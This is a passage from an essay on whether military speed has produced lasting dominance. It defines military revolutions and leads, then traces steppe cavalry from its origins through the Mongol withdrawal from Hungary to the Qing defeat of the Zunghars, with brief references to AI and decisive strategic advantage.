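# Military speed and lasting dominance: from steppe cavalry to artificial intelligence

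## What a speed advantage is and how to tell whether it lasted

Military speed is the ability of an armed force to move, gather or strike before its opponent can respond. The horse archers of the Eurasian steppe had it, as did Napoleon's army corps, the German armoured divisions of 1940 and the American aircraft of the 1991 Gulf War. All of them won victories so one-sided that they startled people at the time, sometimes including the winners. Who won is easier to establish than whether being faster or better coordinated has ever let one power dominate its rivals for long, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

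The word "speed" covers three abilities. The first is movement. In 1859 France sent 250,000 men by rail to fight the Austrians in northern Italy, faster than any army had moved before, as *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley 1999), a study for the RAND research institute, recounts. The second is concentration, which means bringing separate units together for a battle. By the late eighteenth century Europe's growing road network let an army march in several independent columns and still combine them quickly. The third is the ability to strike a target soon after seeing it. The Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had this in mind in 1984 when he described "automated reconnaissance-and-strike complexes" that would join long-range guided weapons to electronic controls. An army can have one of these abilities without the others, as when it has railways but its orders arrive late, or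 when it can strike targets quickly but cannot get troops to the enemy's capital.

### Revolutions, leads and dominance

New equipment seldom delivers any of this by itself. The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich built that point into his definition of a military revolution in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994). By his definition, a revolution occurs when armed forces put new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new operational concepts (plans for using weapons and units together to win a campaign) and a new organisation, in a way that "fundamentally alters the character and conduct of conflict". Fighting power often increases tenfold or more. All four elements are necessary: new technology, the systems that use it, new operational concepts and a new organisation.

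Carrier warfare illustrates all four elements. The technology let aircraft take off from and land on a ship's deck. The system was the carrier with its planes, the concept was to strike an enemy fleet, and above all its carriers, from far beyond gun range, and the organisation was the carrier task force. Britain made the first carrier air raid in 1914, years before any other navy had working carriers, but the American and Japanese navies combined all four elements, as they showed in the Pacific battles of 1942. "Revolution" refers to the size of such a change, not its pace. The US Navy began experimenting with aircraft in 1910 and needed almost three decades to put the combination together.

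Hundley preferred to define a revolution as a change that makes some core skill of a dominant force obsolete or irrelevant, or creates a new core skill in a new dimension of warfare. This definition does not require new technology. Hundley counted the American rebels of the 1770s, who fired from behind cover with the same kinds of weapon as everyone else. Krepinevich's definition would exclude them. The difference matters for the Mongols, who won with horses and bows that steppe peoples had used for many centuries.

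A lead is the period between one side's first effective use of an innovation and the moment a main rival copies or neutralises it. Copying is part of diffusion, the spread of a weapon, method or form of organisation from its first user to others. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that adopters need both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to absorb it. A countermeasure neutralises an innovation by cancelling its advantage without copying it. When cannon began to knock down medieval castles in days, Italian engineers built lower, thicker walls with angled bastions, and sieges again lasted months.

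Dominance is more than a lead. It is one power's ability to impose its will on its main rivals, which is different from winning battles against them. Even against much weaker enemies, a power can win battles without imposing its will. The military historian Murray points out in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* (RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs") that American forces' opponents in Afghanistan outlasted them, despite all the capabilities those forces had added since 1991.

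The most extreme kind of advantage is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for complete world domination. Winning a war is a much smaller achievement. A war has a particular enemy and ends on terms, and the loser may fight again twenty years later, as Germany did after 1918. A decisive strategic advantage has to work against every rival at once, including states that stayed out of the war, and keep working while they all look for a way to counter it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) makes this explicit in a stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every move an opponent could make.

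The bar for dominance also rises with time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that the power to dominate may be much harder to get than the power to destroy. Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still reply with a devastating nuclear strike. A rival can ruin such a state but cannot safely give it orders. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent machines, a decisive military advantage would now have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. The belief that AI could do this has enough adherents that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues,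 2025) treats it as one of the field's main schools of thought.

Bostrom's nearest historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike while the monopoly held. The United States instead offered, in the 1946 Baruch Plan, to hand nuclear technology to an international agency. Stalin refused, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The monopoly ended partly because the United States did not want to use it in the way that preserving it would have required.

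### Three measurements

Asking the same three questions of every case helps keep these ideas apart. How long did the lead last? Did it bring the leading power territory, a peace settlement, tribute, or nothing much? How long did those gains last after the lead ended?

English archers used the longbow to great effect against the French at Crécy in 1346. England kept its lead for a long time because an archer had to train from childhood to draw a 150-pound bow, and the French tried to copy the weapon without success. By the death of Henry V in 1422, the English had driven the French out of northern France, and Henry's heir seemed about to unite the two kingdoms. The French then brought up siege guns and, by Murray's account, needed only a little more than a decade to throw the English out. They used the guns mainly to retake, castle by castle, what the bow had won, rather than to outshoot it.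 The longbow therefore scores most of a century on the first question, very high on the second, and close to zero on the third.

The French guns roughly match the longbow on the first question and do much better on the third. Besieged cities began surrendering to gunfire in much larger numbers in the 1420s, and by 1442, according to Krepinevich, the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. The siege train kept its advantage until the new fortifications spread in the early sixteenth century, so the lead lasted about a century. Normandy and Gascony are still French, five centuries after the lead ended.

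HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that carried only big guns as its main armament, does poorly on every test of whether an advantage lasted. Germany's building programme had partly offset the advantage by 1910, and Britain gained no territory or treaty from those four years. Even so, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, regarded those years with alarm, and he had some reason to. Krepinevich thought that such leads had grown shorter over time but were often decisive if a war was fought during them.

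Dating a lead takes some judgement. Counting from a weapon's invention would be misleading, because engineers had essentially finished the machine gun by the 1870s, but Hundley dates its transformation of European warfare to September 1914. The end of a lead is harder to date because rivals copy gradually, as the phrase "partly offset" suggests. Judging what a side gained from its lead is hardest, because money, allies and the other side's mistakes also win territory. I would trust these figures only to the nearest few years, or the nearest few decades for the older cases.

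### Why a group can stay ahead when its members do not

The answers also depend on who counts as the leader. In Murray's sweeping judgement, the Islamic, Hindu and Chinese civilisations were far ahead of Europe in science, industry and nearly everything else around 1500. Four centuries later Europeans dominated most of the world, but by then Portugal, Spain and Holland, which had each led at some point, were no longer leading powers.

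Murray's explanation is that European states were fighting one another somewhere almost every year, so they had to keep adapting. The bastioned fortress, for example, spread quickly. It first appeared in 1515 at Civitavecchia, a papal port, and by the 1530s it had reached places north of the Alps. The Low Countries built some 43 kilometres of modern defences between 1529 and 1572, and in the 1580s the Spanish were building bastions in Havana.

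This, together with Horowitz's two conditions, helps explain the pattern. Neighbours with similar wealth and armies can copy each other quickly, so none stays ahead for long. An outsider that has missed several rounds of the contest faces the accumulated results of all of them at once. The same rivalry therefore produces short leads within the group and a long lead over outsiders.

Japan is the best check on this reasoning because it joined the contest and then left it. During the civil wars of the sixteenth century, the Japanese adopted gunpowder weapons as fast as the Europeans did and built fortresses with similar features. After the civil wars ended and an invasion of Korea failed disastrously, Japan's rulers withdrew from international competition. When Western powers forced their way in during the nineteenth century, Japan had to catch up quickly. One country cannot prove a theory,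 and Murray adds that Japan also lacked Britain's kind of maritime economy. Still, Japan's history is what one would expect if constant rivalry drove military progress. How long a lead lasted also depends on whose lead is measured, since "the West" stayed ahead for centuries but Spain for a much shorter time.

### The armies nobody remembers

Steppe cavalry, the Napoleonic and Prussian armies, European fleets, blitzkrieg and precision-guided weapons suit these questions because in each case one side was clearly faster at something, historians can date the fighting, and at least some rivals had time to respond. The cases also differ in era, terrain and kind of speed. But they are a poor sample of fast armies in general, because people remember them for having won.

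It is hard to say how poor. Hundley guessed that about as many revolutions have failed as succeeded, and listed the nuclear-powered military aircraft and the electromagnetic gun among the failures. Kendrick Kuo of the US Naval War College reviewed the field in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021) and found that researchers had built and tested virtually all their theories on innovations that improved performance. Stephen Rosen, a leading scholar of the subject, had searched the American record for clear cases of bad innovation and reported finding none.

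Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, offers the British army in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 as a counterexample. The interwar army had embraced tanks so thoroughly that it sent out armoured brigades made up almost entirely of them, expecting them to fight with hardly any help from infantry or artillery. These brigades did badly. Britain's losses to German armour are usually blamed instead on conservative generals who had stifled the tank. Kuo argues that such failures are most likely when a state's commitments exceed its resources, so that the army strips its proven forces to fund a gamble. Few lists of military revolutions include this British force, although it was modern, mobile and innovative.

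Hindsight adds to the distortion. Tuck (2023), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, connects the belief in successive military revolutions to a habit of explaining every surprising victory as the triumph of innovators over the old guard, with 1940 and 1991 as leading examples. Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, argues that early adopters are usually risk-takers rather than people with better foresight. Germany's method succeeded in France but fell short in Russia. If it had failed in France first, people might now cite 1940 as a warning against recklessness.

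All this makes speed look more rewarding than it was. If even the famous successes brought short leads and fragile gains, counting the forgotten failures can only weaken the case for lasting dominance.

A less noticed bias in the other direction makes leads look shorter than they would in contests between unequal or distant societies. Krepinevich's list of revolutions since the fourteenth century comes overwhelmingly from European states and their close competitors, where copying was easiest. Including the steppe and the overseas empires corrects for some of this, since many of the peoples they attacked lacked the pastures or shipyards to respond in kind.

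## Steppe cavalry, c. 1000 BCE to 1760

The Eurasian steppe is a belt of dry grassland that runs, with a few breaks, from Mongolia to Hungary. Farming states lay along its edges, and for more than two thousand years the steppe's herding peoples raided them, traded with them, took tribute from them and sometimes ruled them. The herders were few. *Firearms* (Chase 2003), a history of guns up to 1700, puts the population of all Mongolia in 1206 at no more than two million, and the Mongols had no cities and made no iron or steel. No other fast army kept its advantage for nearly as long. Rivals could learn to ride and shoot as the herders did, but they lacked the grassland that fed the herders' horses.

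### The bit, the bow and the spare horses

People rode horses long before they fought from them. Worn horse teeth from Kazakhstan suggest very early riding, but Turchin, Currie and Turner (2016), in *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare*, start their chronology of cavalry only around 1000 BCE. They follow the historian Robert Drews, who argued that the bronze jointed snaffle bit made fighting on horseback practical. This two-part linked mouthpiece, which appeared in the Caucasus around that time, gave riders much firmer control of their horses. Mounted combat was still awkward at first. Assyrian carvings of the ninth century BCE show men riding in pairs, one shooting while the other managed both horses.

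The steppe rider's weapon was the composite bow, which had a wooden core with horn glued to the side facing the archer and sinew to the far side. Drawing a bow squeezes the near side and stretches the far side. Horn resists squeezing 3.5 times as well as wood, and sinew stretches five times as far as hardwood before it breaks, according to Rumschlag's *One Bow (or Stirrup) Is Not Equal to Another*. A short bow could therefore store as much energy as a long one. The limbs also curved away from the archer, which put them under tension before the draw began and gave the archer more leverage. Many of these bows measured less than three feet when strung, against six feet or more for an English longbow, so a rider could swing one from side to side across a horse. But damp and temperature changes could warp the limbs. A fourteenth-century author from the Mamluks, the slave-soldiers who ruled Egypt,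 advised archers to sleep with the bow inside their clothes.

Shooting from the saddle took years to learn, and herders learned much of it through their daily work. Chase reports that Mongol children had their own horses at three and carried small bows at four or five. Since every man could ride and shoot, nearly all could serve while women and children kept the herds, so a small population could field a large army. Rumschlag warns that nomads still needed as much training as professional soldiers before they could fight as an army.

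Steppe horses live on grass alone, while the horses of farming armies usually need grain. A Mongol soldier took several with him, five or six by most historians' estimates. According to a HistoryNet article on the logistics of grass, the soldier rode one horse, two carried baggage and two rested. Most were mares, whose milk the soldiers fermented and drank. By the article's count, half a pound of mutton and two quarts of this drink provided about 2,900 calories a day, compared with just under 2,000 from the basic European army ration of a pound of meat and a pound of bread. Five horses and one or two sheep could feed a man for up to two-thirds of a year.

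Grass also limited the size of steppe armies. A big herd strips a pasture quickly, so a large force had to split up and keep moving. When Batu, a grandson of Chinggis (Genghis) Khan, ruled the western steppe, his royal camp got its daily milk from thirty camps, each a day's journey away with a hundred mares.

Horses, bows and freedom from supply wagons let steppe armies choose their fights. The Mongols sent scouts in every direction before they moved. They shot at the enemy from a distance. If that failed, they pretended to flee to draw pursuers into an ambush, or left the district and came back once the enemy had relaxed. They closed in only when they expected to win. In *The Western Way of War II*, Turchin describes the dilemma this created for a farming state. If it gathered its army in one place, the nomads raided undefended towns elsewhere, but if it spread the army out to protect the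 towns, the nomads gathered and destroyed the garrisons one at a time.

### How fast they really were

Popular accounts describe Mongol armies as very fast. For comparison, people walk at about three miles an hour, but a large infantry army covers far less than 24 miles in an eight-hour march. *New Acquisitions*, a post on the military historian Bret Devereaux's blog ACOUP, attributes this to the length of the column. A brigade of 3,000 men with sixty wagons fills about a mile and a half of road. With 10,000 men, the last soldier waits two or three hours before setting off, and the head of the column has to halt early so that the last soldier can reach the same camp by night.

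Figures for the Mongols differ widely because they measure different things. The lower ones are the historian John Masson Smith Jr.'s calculations, reported second-hand in Video Highlight's *How Genghis Khan Supplied his Army*, a summary of a documentary.

| Army | Distance per day | Kind of rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large infantry army with wagons | 13–19 km | ordinary day's march | ACOUP |
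| Infantry on a forced march | about 56 km | short burst that exhausts the men | ACOUP |
| Mongols, western campaign of the 1230s | about 27 km | average over a campaign | Video Highlight |
| Mongols, other campaigns | 22–24 km | average over a campaign | Video Highlight |
| Mongols, march to the Middle East, 1250s | about 15 km | average over a campaign | Video Highlight |
| Mongols at their fastest | up to 97 km | burst | ACOUP |

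Devereaux writes that the Mongols could manage the top figure "over long periods". That is hard to believe of a whole army, given Smith's averages and the hours grass-fed horses need each day to graze, so it is safer to read the figure as a short burst.

Over a whole campaign, the Mongols covered somewhat more ground per day than infantry, and on the march to the Middle East hardly any more. This comparison slightly understates their speed, since a campaign average presumably includes days of rest, while the infantry figure is for a day spent marching. The averages also leave out most of what made steppe armies dangerous. A force that had fattened its horses on fresh pasture could ride for about a week with almost no concern for supply, off the roads and in several columns at once. A defender might therefore have no warning of an attack, even by an army whose average speed was modest.

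### Copying the cavalry without the grass

Turchin and colleagues count a region as having mounted warfare only once riders make up at least five per cent of its armies. By that rule, mounted warfare began on the grasslands north of the Black Sea around 1000 BCE and had spread throughout the steppe by the eighth century BCE. Towards the end of that century, Cimmerian and Scythian horsemen were raiding the Middle East. In the sixth century BCE, the Persians spread cavalry across an empire reaching from Egypt to the Indus. In northern China, King Wuling of the state of Zhao pushed his people to adopt riding and mounted archery in 307 BCE, about 150 years after the first recorded contact with the Xiongnu, a steppe people to the north. Japan had cavalry by the fourth century CE.

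The practice took about 700 years to reach Zhao and about 1,300 to reach Japan. These dates are approximate. Turchin and colleagues chose 1000 BCE as the midpoint of a range from 1200 to 800 BCE, and scholars still disagree about whether the Di, who destroyed the Chinese state of Wei in 660 BCE, rode to war. Yet the map shows clearly enough that distance and terrain governed how fast the practice spread. Peoples in regular contact with horsemen, such as the Assyrians, took up riding early.

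Persia and China both copied steppe cavalry in antiquity, but this did not end the steppe's lead because they struggled to supply their large mounted forces with horses. Both had the money and organisation that Horowitz considers necessary for adopting a new way of war. However, horses thrive on grassy plains, and most farmland is either unsuitable for grazing or too valuable as cropland. Turchin gives the example of ancient Greece, where only Thessaly could raise horses in quantity, so Athens and Sparta fought on foot. Larger states set up breeding programmes or bought horses from the steppe, and those that bought them depended on the people they most needed cavalry to fight. Securing horses preoccupied Eurasian empires into the nineteenth century.

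Buying the horses did not reproduce the system, either. A stabled, grain-fed horse needs wagons to bring its grain, and the wagons slow the army down again. As Devereaux wrote in answer to a reader's question on ACOUP, "You can't 'half-Mongol it'". The breeding, food, style of fighting and way of life all depended on one another.

Settled states also could not easily strike back. The nomads' only vital possession was their herds, which grazed far out on the grassland, where an invading army had trouble finding them and could not feed itself while it looked. Chase explains the imbalance by saying that "armies have to eat". Settled rulers could, however, divide their enemies. A tribe could not cross a rival's pastures without a fight, and its warriors could not ride far into farming country while a hostile tribe threatened their families. Setting tribes against one another cost less than campaigning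 and often worked better, until someone united them.

Steppe peoples also kept improving their equipment, which helps explain why some did much better than others. Rumschlag compares the Huns of the fifth century CE with the Mongols of the thirteenth. The Huns stiffened their bows with bone plates, which stopped the limbs warping but added weight, so less of the bow's energy reached the arrow. They also rode without stirrups. A rider with stirrups can stand, let his knees absorb the jolting and use his legs and back to draw a more powerful bow. The Mongols had stirrups and bows that weighed less. Even under Attila, the Huns never beat a full-strength Roman field army, whereas the Mongols regularly beat the best armies of powerful states.

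The technical comparison rests on little physical evidence, since archaeologists have found two complete bows from the Mongol period and no complete Hun bow. Rumschlag also concedes that other nomads had much the same riding equipment as the Mongols and achieved far less. Equipment may explain why the steppe's advantage persisted, but not why the Mongols were so much more successful than other nomads.

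### The Mongol Empire

In 1206 Temüjin, the son of a minor chieftain, united the tribes north of China and took the title Chinggis Khan. By 1279 his family had conquered China, Central Asia, Russia and Iran. According to Chase, most of the civilised belt from Europe to East Asia came under rulers of nomadic origin at some point in the thirteenth century, the exceptions being western Europe, southern India and Japan.

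Organisation was the first thing that set the Mongols apart from earlier confederations. Chinggis arranged his warriors in units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand (the *tümen*). The decimal scheme was an old steppe tradition, and units often fell short of their nominal size, but it gave commanders standard formations that they could send along separate routes and reunite. European armies of the time were made up of noblemen's followings, whose size depended on each lord's influence.

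Mongol soldiers had already learned to separate and regroup in the great hunt, or *nerge*. Riders formed a line so long that those at one end could not see those at the other. The ends advanced faster than the middle and curved inwards until the line became a ring, which the riders then tightened around the game. HistoryNet's article describes Mongol campaigns as the same manoeuvre on the scale of a country. To carry messages over longer distances, Chinggis's son and successor Ögedei set up a network of relay posts where official riders could change horses.

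The invasion of Hungary in 1241 shows how the whole system worked. Late in 1240 the Mongols drove a rival steppe people, the Cumans, over the Carpathian mountains into Hungary, then pulled back four or five days' ride from the frontier. Master Roger, an Italian churchman whom they later captured, explained that they did this to save the grass for their horses' return and to keep the Hungarians from hearing news of them. In March Batu and the veteran general Subutai led the main army through the Verecke Pass, while other columns crossed the mountains further south. A separate army rode through Poland to keep the Poles from helping the Hungarians.

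On 9 April the northern Mongol army defeated the Poles and the Teutonic Knights at Liegnitz. Two days later, nearly 500 kilometres away, the main army destroyed the Hungarian royal army at Mohi. Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016), in *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242*, call this degree of coordination "utterly unknown in Europe". They put the invading force at probably 130,000 men, although historians still argue about the size of Mongol armies. The battle at Mohi was closer than its result suggests. According to Chinese records of the Mongol government, Batu wanted to withdraw during the fighting, and Subutai talked him out of it.

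Horse archers could not breach city walls, so the Mongols made the peoples they had conquered do their siege work. The campaign against Baghdad shows both this method and how it slowed them. Mongol armies had set up bases on the pastures of Azerbaijan as early as 1229, and they subdued many smaller rulers in the region. *Hülegü Moves West* (Smith, 2007) recounts that they still could not overawe or defeat the caliph in Baghdad or the Ismaili "Assassins" in their mountain fortresses. In 1253 the new Great Khan, Möngke, sent his brother Hülegü to subdue them. Hülegü's army set out from Mongolia with its families, flocks and ox-carts, while officials went ahead to reserve pasture along the route. This was the slowest of the campaigns in Smith's figures. When Hülegü closed on Baghdad in the winter of 1257–58, three wings of his own army and two more *tümens* from the west approached from different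 directions, and the caliph's commanders could not tell where the main blow would fall. The siege relied on equipment that the carts had brought and on soldiers from subject peoples. Hülegü's army took the city in weeks, after faster columns had raided the region for more than twenty years without capturing it.

Southern China took even longer to conquer. The fortress of Xiangyang, which guarded the way to the Yangzi, held out for about five years until engineers from Mongol-ruled Persia built heavy stone-throwing machines outside it in 1273. By then the Mongols were also using Chinese infantry and river fleets, and their armies became less like the original ones as they conquered more.

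The united empire did not outlast these campaigns. Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the succession, and central control was gone after 1260. Four branches of the family then ruled separately in China, Central Asia, Iran and Russia, and sometimes fought one another. In 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt beat a Mongol force at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. Many of the Mamluks were themselves Turks from the steppe who fought as horse archers, so theirs was one of the few armies that shared the Mongols' skills.

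The weakness was political, and earlier steppe rulers had shared it. A chief held a confederation together by handing out goods that the herders could not make, so he had to keep trading on good terms or keep winning in war. Chase notes that confederations could collapse spectacularly when their leaders failed to provide these goods. Chinggis's heirs had so much to hand out that they could become rivals.

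### Why the Mongols left Hungary

The Mongols left Hungary in the spring of 1242, a year after their victory at Mohi, and never came back to stay. Their reason for leaving helps show how strong their military lead was. If stone castles stopped them, a countermeasure to steppe cavalry already existed in the thirteenth century, whereas if they left because a ruler had died or the grass had failed, Europe was just lucky.

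There are several reasons to doubt the usual textbook explanation for the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242, that Batu turned back after Ögedei's death in December 1241 to help choose the next Great Khan. The idea goes back to a papal envoy who visited Mongolia in 1246. Pow (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *Conquest and Withdrawal*, points out that Batu never went to Mongolia and settled on the lower Volga instead. A messenger would also have had to reach Hungary in less than four months, across thousands of kilometres of newly conquered country where the relay posts may not yet have existed. Wilson (2026), in *Conquest and Withdrawal*, a review of the 2025 book based on the dissertation, reports that the recorded journey times Pow collected make this look impossible. The Persian historian Rashid al-Din, who served the Mongol rulers of Iran, also wrote that the retreat began before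 the news arrived.

Another explanation for the Mongols' withdrawal from Hungary in 1242 is the land. In the 1970s the historian Denis Sinor argued that the Hungarian plain had too little pasture for so many horses. Büntgen and Di Cosmo offered a version based on the weather of a single year. Tree rings from the Alps and the Carpathians show four warm summers from 1238 to 1241, then a sharp cooling in 1242. Chroniclers describe heavy snow and a frozen Danube in the winter of 1241–42. The ice let the Mongols cross into western Hungary, but Büntgen and Di Cosmo argue that the thaw then turned the lowlands to marsh, which left the horses short of grass, made siege engines hard to move, and kept the cavalry from gathering in strength. They cite Székesfehérvár, which Master Roger says the Mongols could not take because the snow and ice were about to melt, and Trogir on the Croatian coast, where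 mud kept them from the walls.

In *Climate of doubt* (2017), Pinke, Ferenczi, Pow and colleagues disputed nearly every step of this argument. They wrote that spring floods usually improve grazing on the dry Hungarian plain, and that crop records from 1921 to 2010 show higher yields in wetter years. Székesfehérvár stood among marshes in every season, and the water around Trogir was seawater. Batu later made his headquarters beside the marshy Volga delta. The Mongols lived off their own herds and left with loaded wagons, and the famine that followed struck the Hungarians, who had been unable to sow or harvest. Pinke and colleagues also showed that the plain could feed very large herds. By the sixteenth century, Hungary's cattle exports sometimes exceeded 200,000 head, which implies millions of animals at pasture.

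In their *Reply to 'Climate of doubt'* (2017), Büntgen and Di Cosmo stood by their hypothesis. They objected that yields from drained, modern farmland are poor evidence for conditions in thirteenth-century Hungary, and that Pinke and colleagues had confused the land's productivity with how well cavalry could operate on it. They added that a town that always had marshes around it supports the view that marshes hindered the Mongols.

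The objection about modern crop data is fair, but the hypothesis still looks weak. Permanent marshes cannot explain why the Mongols withdrew in 1242 in particular. The tree rings record summer conditions, and the Mongols left before the summer of 1242. The rings also show that year's exceptional wetness in north-western Hungary and nearby countries, not on the great plain east of the Danube, where most of the Mongols' grazing lay. The best evidence for a difficult spring is therefore a few lines in the chronicles, which is thin support for this explanation of the retreat.

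Pow's answer has changed over time. His master's thesis, *Deep ditches and well-built walls* (Pow 2012), argued that the Mongols of the 1240s lacked the men and siege engines to overcome European fortifications. Archaeology has since given some support to the idea that Hungary resisted better than the chroniclers suggested. *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42* (Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues 2018) mapped buried coin hoards and the remains of massacres and found them concentrated on the great plain, where villagers who had dug ditches around their churches could not hold out. The damage was lighter west of the Danube. Hungarian troops broke the ice on the river and fought on it daily to delay a crossing, and the citadel of Esztergom and the monastery of Pannonhalma never fell. King Béla later told the pope that the river line had held for ten months. He had a motive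 to praise the river line, since he was justifying his decision to fortify it, but the Mongols did take about nine months to cross the Danube. It was only 160 kilometres beyond Mohi, and they had crossed larger rivers before.

According to Wilson, Pow no longer relies on a single cause in the 2025 book. Years of campaigning across Eurasia had worn down the army, and its leaders took risks by commanding assaults on walls in person. Pow identifies at least three fights in Europe that the Mongols lost or won with ruinous losses. In Pow's account, Batu judged that conquering Europe would need a large army raised for that purpose, and he left expecting to return with one. Nobody ever sent that army because two Great Khans died, in 1248 and 1259, and the empire broke up.

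This is the most convincing explanation available, although a theory with several causes is harder to disprove than a theory with one. It also gives stone walls a believable role. They made conquest harder but not impossible, and rulers in Hungary, Poland and western Ukraine learned from this and built more of them in places that were hard to reach. Wilson compares Europe with southern China. If the Mongols had failed to cross the Yangzi, historians would now call it an impassable barrier to northern horsemen. The Mongols did cross it, because the khans were willing to spend decades and enormous resources on the attempt.

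### Why guns took so long to matter

Chinese craftsmen invented firearms in the twelfth century, before the Mongols had an empire, yet steppe cavalry remained dangerous for another five hundred years. Chase attributes the delay to the limits of early guns. Publishers Weekly's *Firearms*, a review of his book, describes them as heavy, slow to fire, inaccurate and barely manageable on horseback. They worked in sieges and against infantry who had to stand and fight, which nomads did not have to do. To use guns against nomads, an army needed foot soldiers fast enough to get within range, and De Re Militari's *Firearms*, another review, stresses that China could not maintain such a force.

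Chase uses this to explain why Europeans perfected a Chinese invention. Of the regions with the necessary skill in metals and chemistry, only western Europe and Japan faced no threat from nomads, and firearms developed fastest there. They developed more slowly in Russia and the Ottoman Empire, which fought nomads on one frontier and settled states on another. China, India and the rest of the Middle East invested in cavalry. By 1644 a Chinese military manual ranked Ottoman muskets first and European ones second, and its author considered older Chinese guns ineffective by comparison.

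Chase argues that a state's progress depended on whom it fought. Murray credited Europe's progress to constant war among its states, but Chase replies that nearly every region with similar technology was also at war almost constantly, so the fighting alone cannot explain the difference. If Chase is right, the steppe's advantage was self-sustaining for a while, because states under attack from horsemen had little reason to improve the weapon that would eventually help defeat the horsemen.

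The historian Barend Noordam, quoted in Inkstick's *Drilling Down Part I*, argues that soldiers in Ming China developed volley fire, in which ranks take turns to shoot, mainly to counter nomadic cavalry. He sees signs of the same thing in other empires along the steppe. This is a problem for Chase's claim that the nomad threat led China to neglect firearms. It is less of a problem for Chase's point about mobility, since volleys could help infantry survive an attack by horsemen but could not help them catch the horsemen afterwards.

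### The end of the Zunghars

The last steppe power to threaten China was the Zunghar state, which western Mongols built in the seventeenth century in what is now northern Xinjiang. According to *Defying the Nomadic versus Sedentary Dichotomy*, a thesis on the state's reforms, its rulers made their own gunpowder weapons, opened mines and workshops, encouraged farming and issued laws for the whole empire. Because a steppe people could make guns too, firearms alone did not decide the contest with China.

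The historian Peter Perdue argues in *China Marches West* (2005) that the decisive change was in supply. For centuries, a Chinese army could stay on the steppe for only about three months before its food ran out, because the animals pulling the grain carts also had to eat. The nomads needed only to retreat and wait. The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, set out to remove that limit. Its Manchu rulers had their own cavalry, Mongol allies, and the most productive farm economy in the world.

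Their first great effort, in 1696, nearly failed. The Kangxi emperor sent three armies across the Gobi against the Zunghar ruler Galdan, leading the central one himself, with a second to the east and a third, under the general Fiyanggu, to the west. Galdan fled from the emperor's army, which was running short of food and soon had to turn back. He rode into Fiyanggu's hungry and exhausted troops at Jao Modo, near present-day Ulaanbaatar, and lost most of his army. The emperor's forces had finally caught a steppe army on the steppe, using converging columns as the Mongols had in Hungary. But a nephew had already seized the Zunghar homeland while Galdan was away, so Galdan had nowhere to withdraw to, and he died the following year.

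The Zunghar state outlasted him by almost sixty years, and in 1731 it destroyed a large Qing force that had marched too far west. The Qing responded by building up stores. Officials bought grain on the markets of north-western China and moved it in stages along the Gansu corridor, the strip of oases that leads towards Central Asia, to depots within reach of the Zunghar heartland. Soldiers planted crops at the forward bases. This was slow and expensive, but it gradually removed the three-month limit.

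The Qing also used diplomacy to keep Russia from helping their enemy. Steppe peoples had always been able to move away from a strong enemy or find another power to support them, and by then Russia, which had expanded across Siberia to the north, was the obvious power to turn to. Treaties of 1689 and 1727 gave the Russians a settled border and access to Chinese trade, and in return Russia stayed out of the war. Perdue regards this neutrality as essential to the Qing victory.

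The Zunghars were already falling apart when the Qing invaded in 1755. The thesis on their reforms traces the collapse to a violent strain of smallpox, which crippled the economy and the army and set off power struggles among the nobles. The Qianlong emperor sent two armies west, with a Zunghar nobleman named Amursana among the commanders, and they met little resistance. Amursana then rebelled because the emperor would not make him ruler of all the Zunghars, and the Qing returned to destroy the people as well as the state. Amursana escaped to Russian territory in 1757 and died there of smallpox. The nineteenth-century Chinese historian Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed forty per cent of the Zunghars and Qing troops killed thirty per cent, while another twenty per cent fled to the Russians or the Kazakhs. By 1760 the Qing also held the oasis cities to the south.

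It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the grain depots. Smallpox and civil war might have let a less well-supplied army win in 1755. But earlier Chinese dynasties had also seen steppe confederations fall apart and had seldom managed to occupy the grassland afterwards, whereas the depots let the Qing stay.

The steppe's lead over its settled neighbours lasted from about the eighth century BCE to the middle of the eighteenth century CE, some 2,500 years, although it narrowed whenever the tribes quarrelled. No single steppe people held it for nearly that long. The united Mongol Empire lasted 54 years, Mongol rule ended in Iran in 1335 and in China in 1368, and Attila's empire fell apart soon after his death. The main exception among the Mongols was the branch that stayed on the grassland north of the Black Sea and took tribute from the Russian princes for more than two centuries.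 Turkish dynasties in the Middle East were also long-lived. Chase found that from the eleventh century into the nineteenth, Turks or Mongols founded practically every major Muslim dynasty from North Africa to India. But those rulers lived among farmers and cities, and had given up the steppe nomads' oldest protection, riding away to where no army could follow.

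## Napoleon's army corps and Prussia's railways, 1805 to 1871

The Mongols in Hungary and the Qing on the steppe caught their enemies by sending columns along separate routes and joining them for the battle. European generals of the eighteenth century usually kept an army in one body, because the whole enemy force could destroy a separate column before help arrived. Napoleon made his columns strong enough to hold out until help came. Two generations later the Prussian army used the same idea with more men, and brought them to the frontier by train. Napoleon lost all his conquests within ten years of his best campaign, whereas Prussia kept its gains until 1918.

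### How the corps worked

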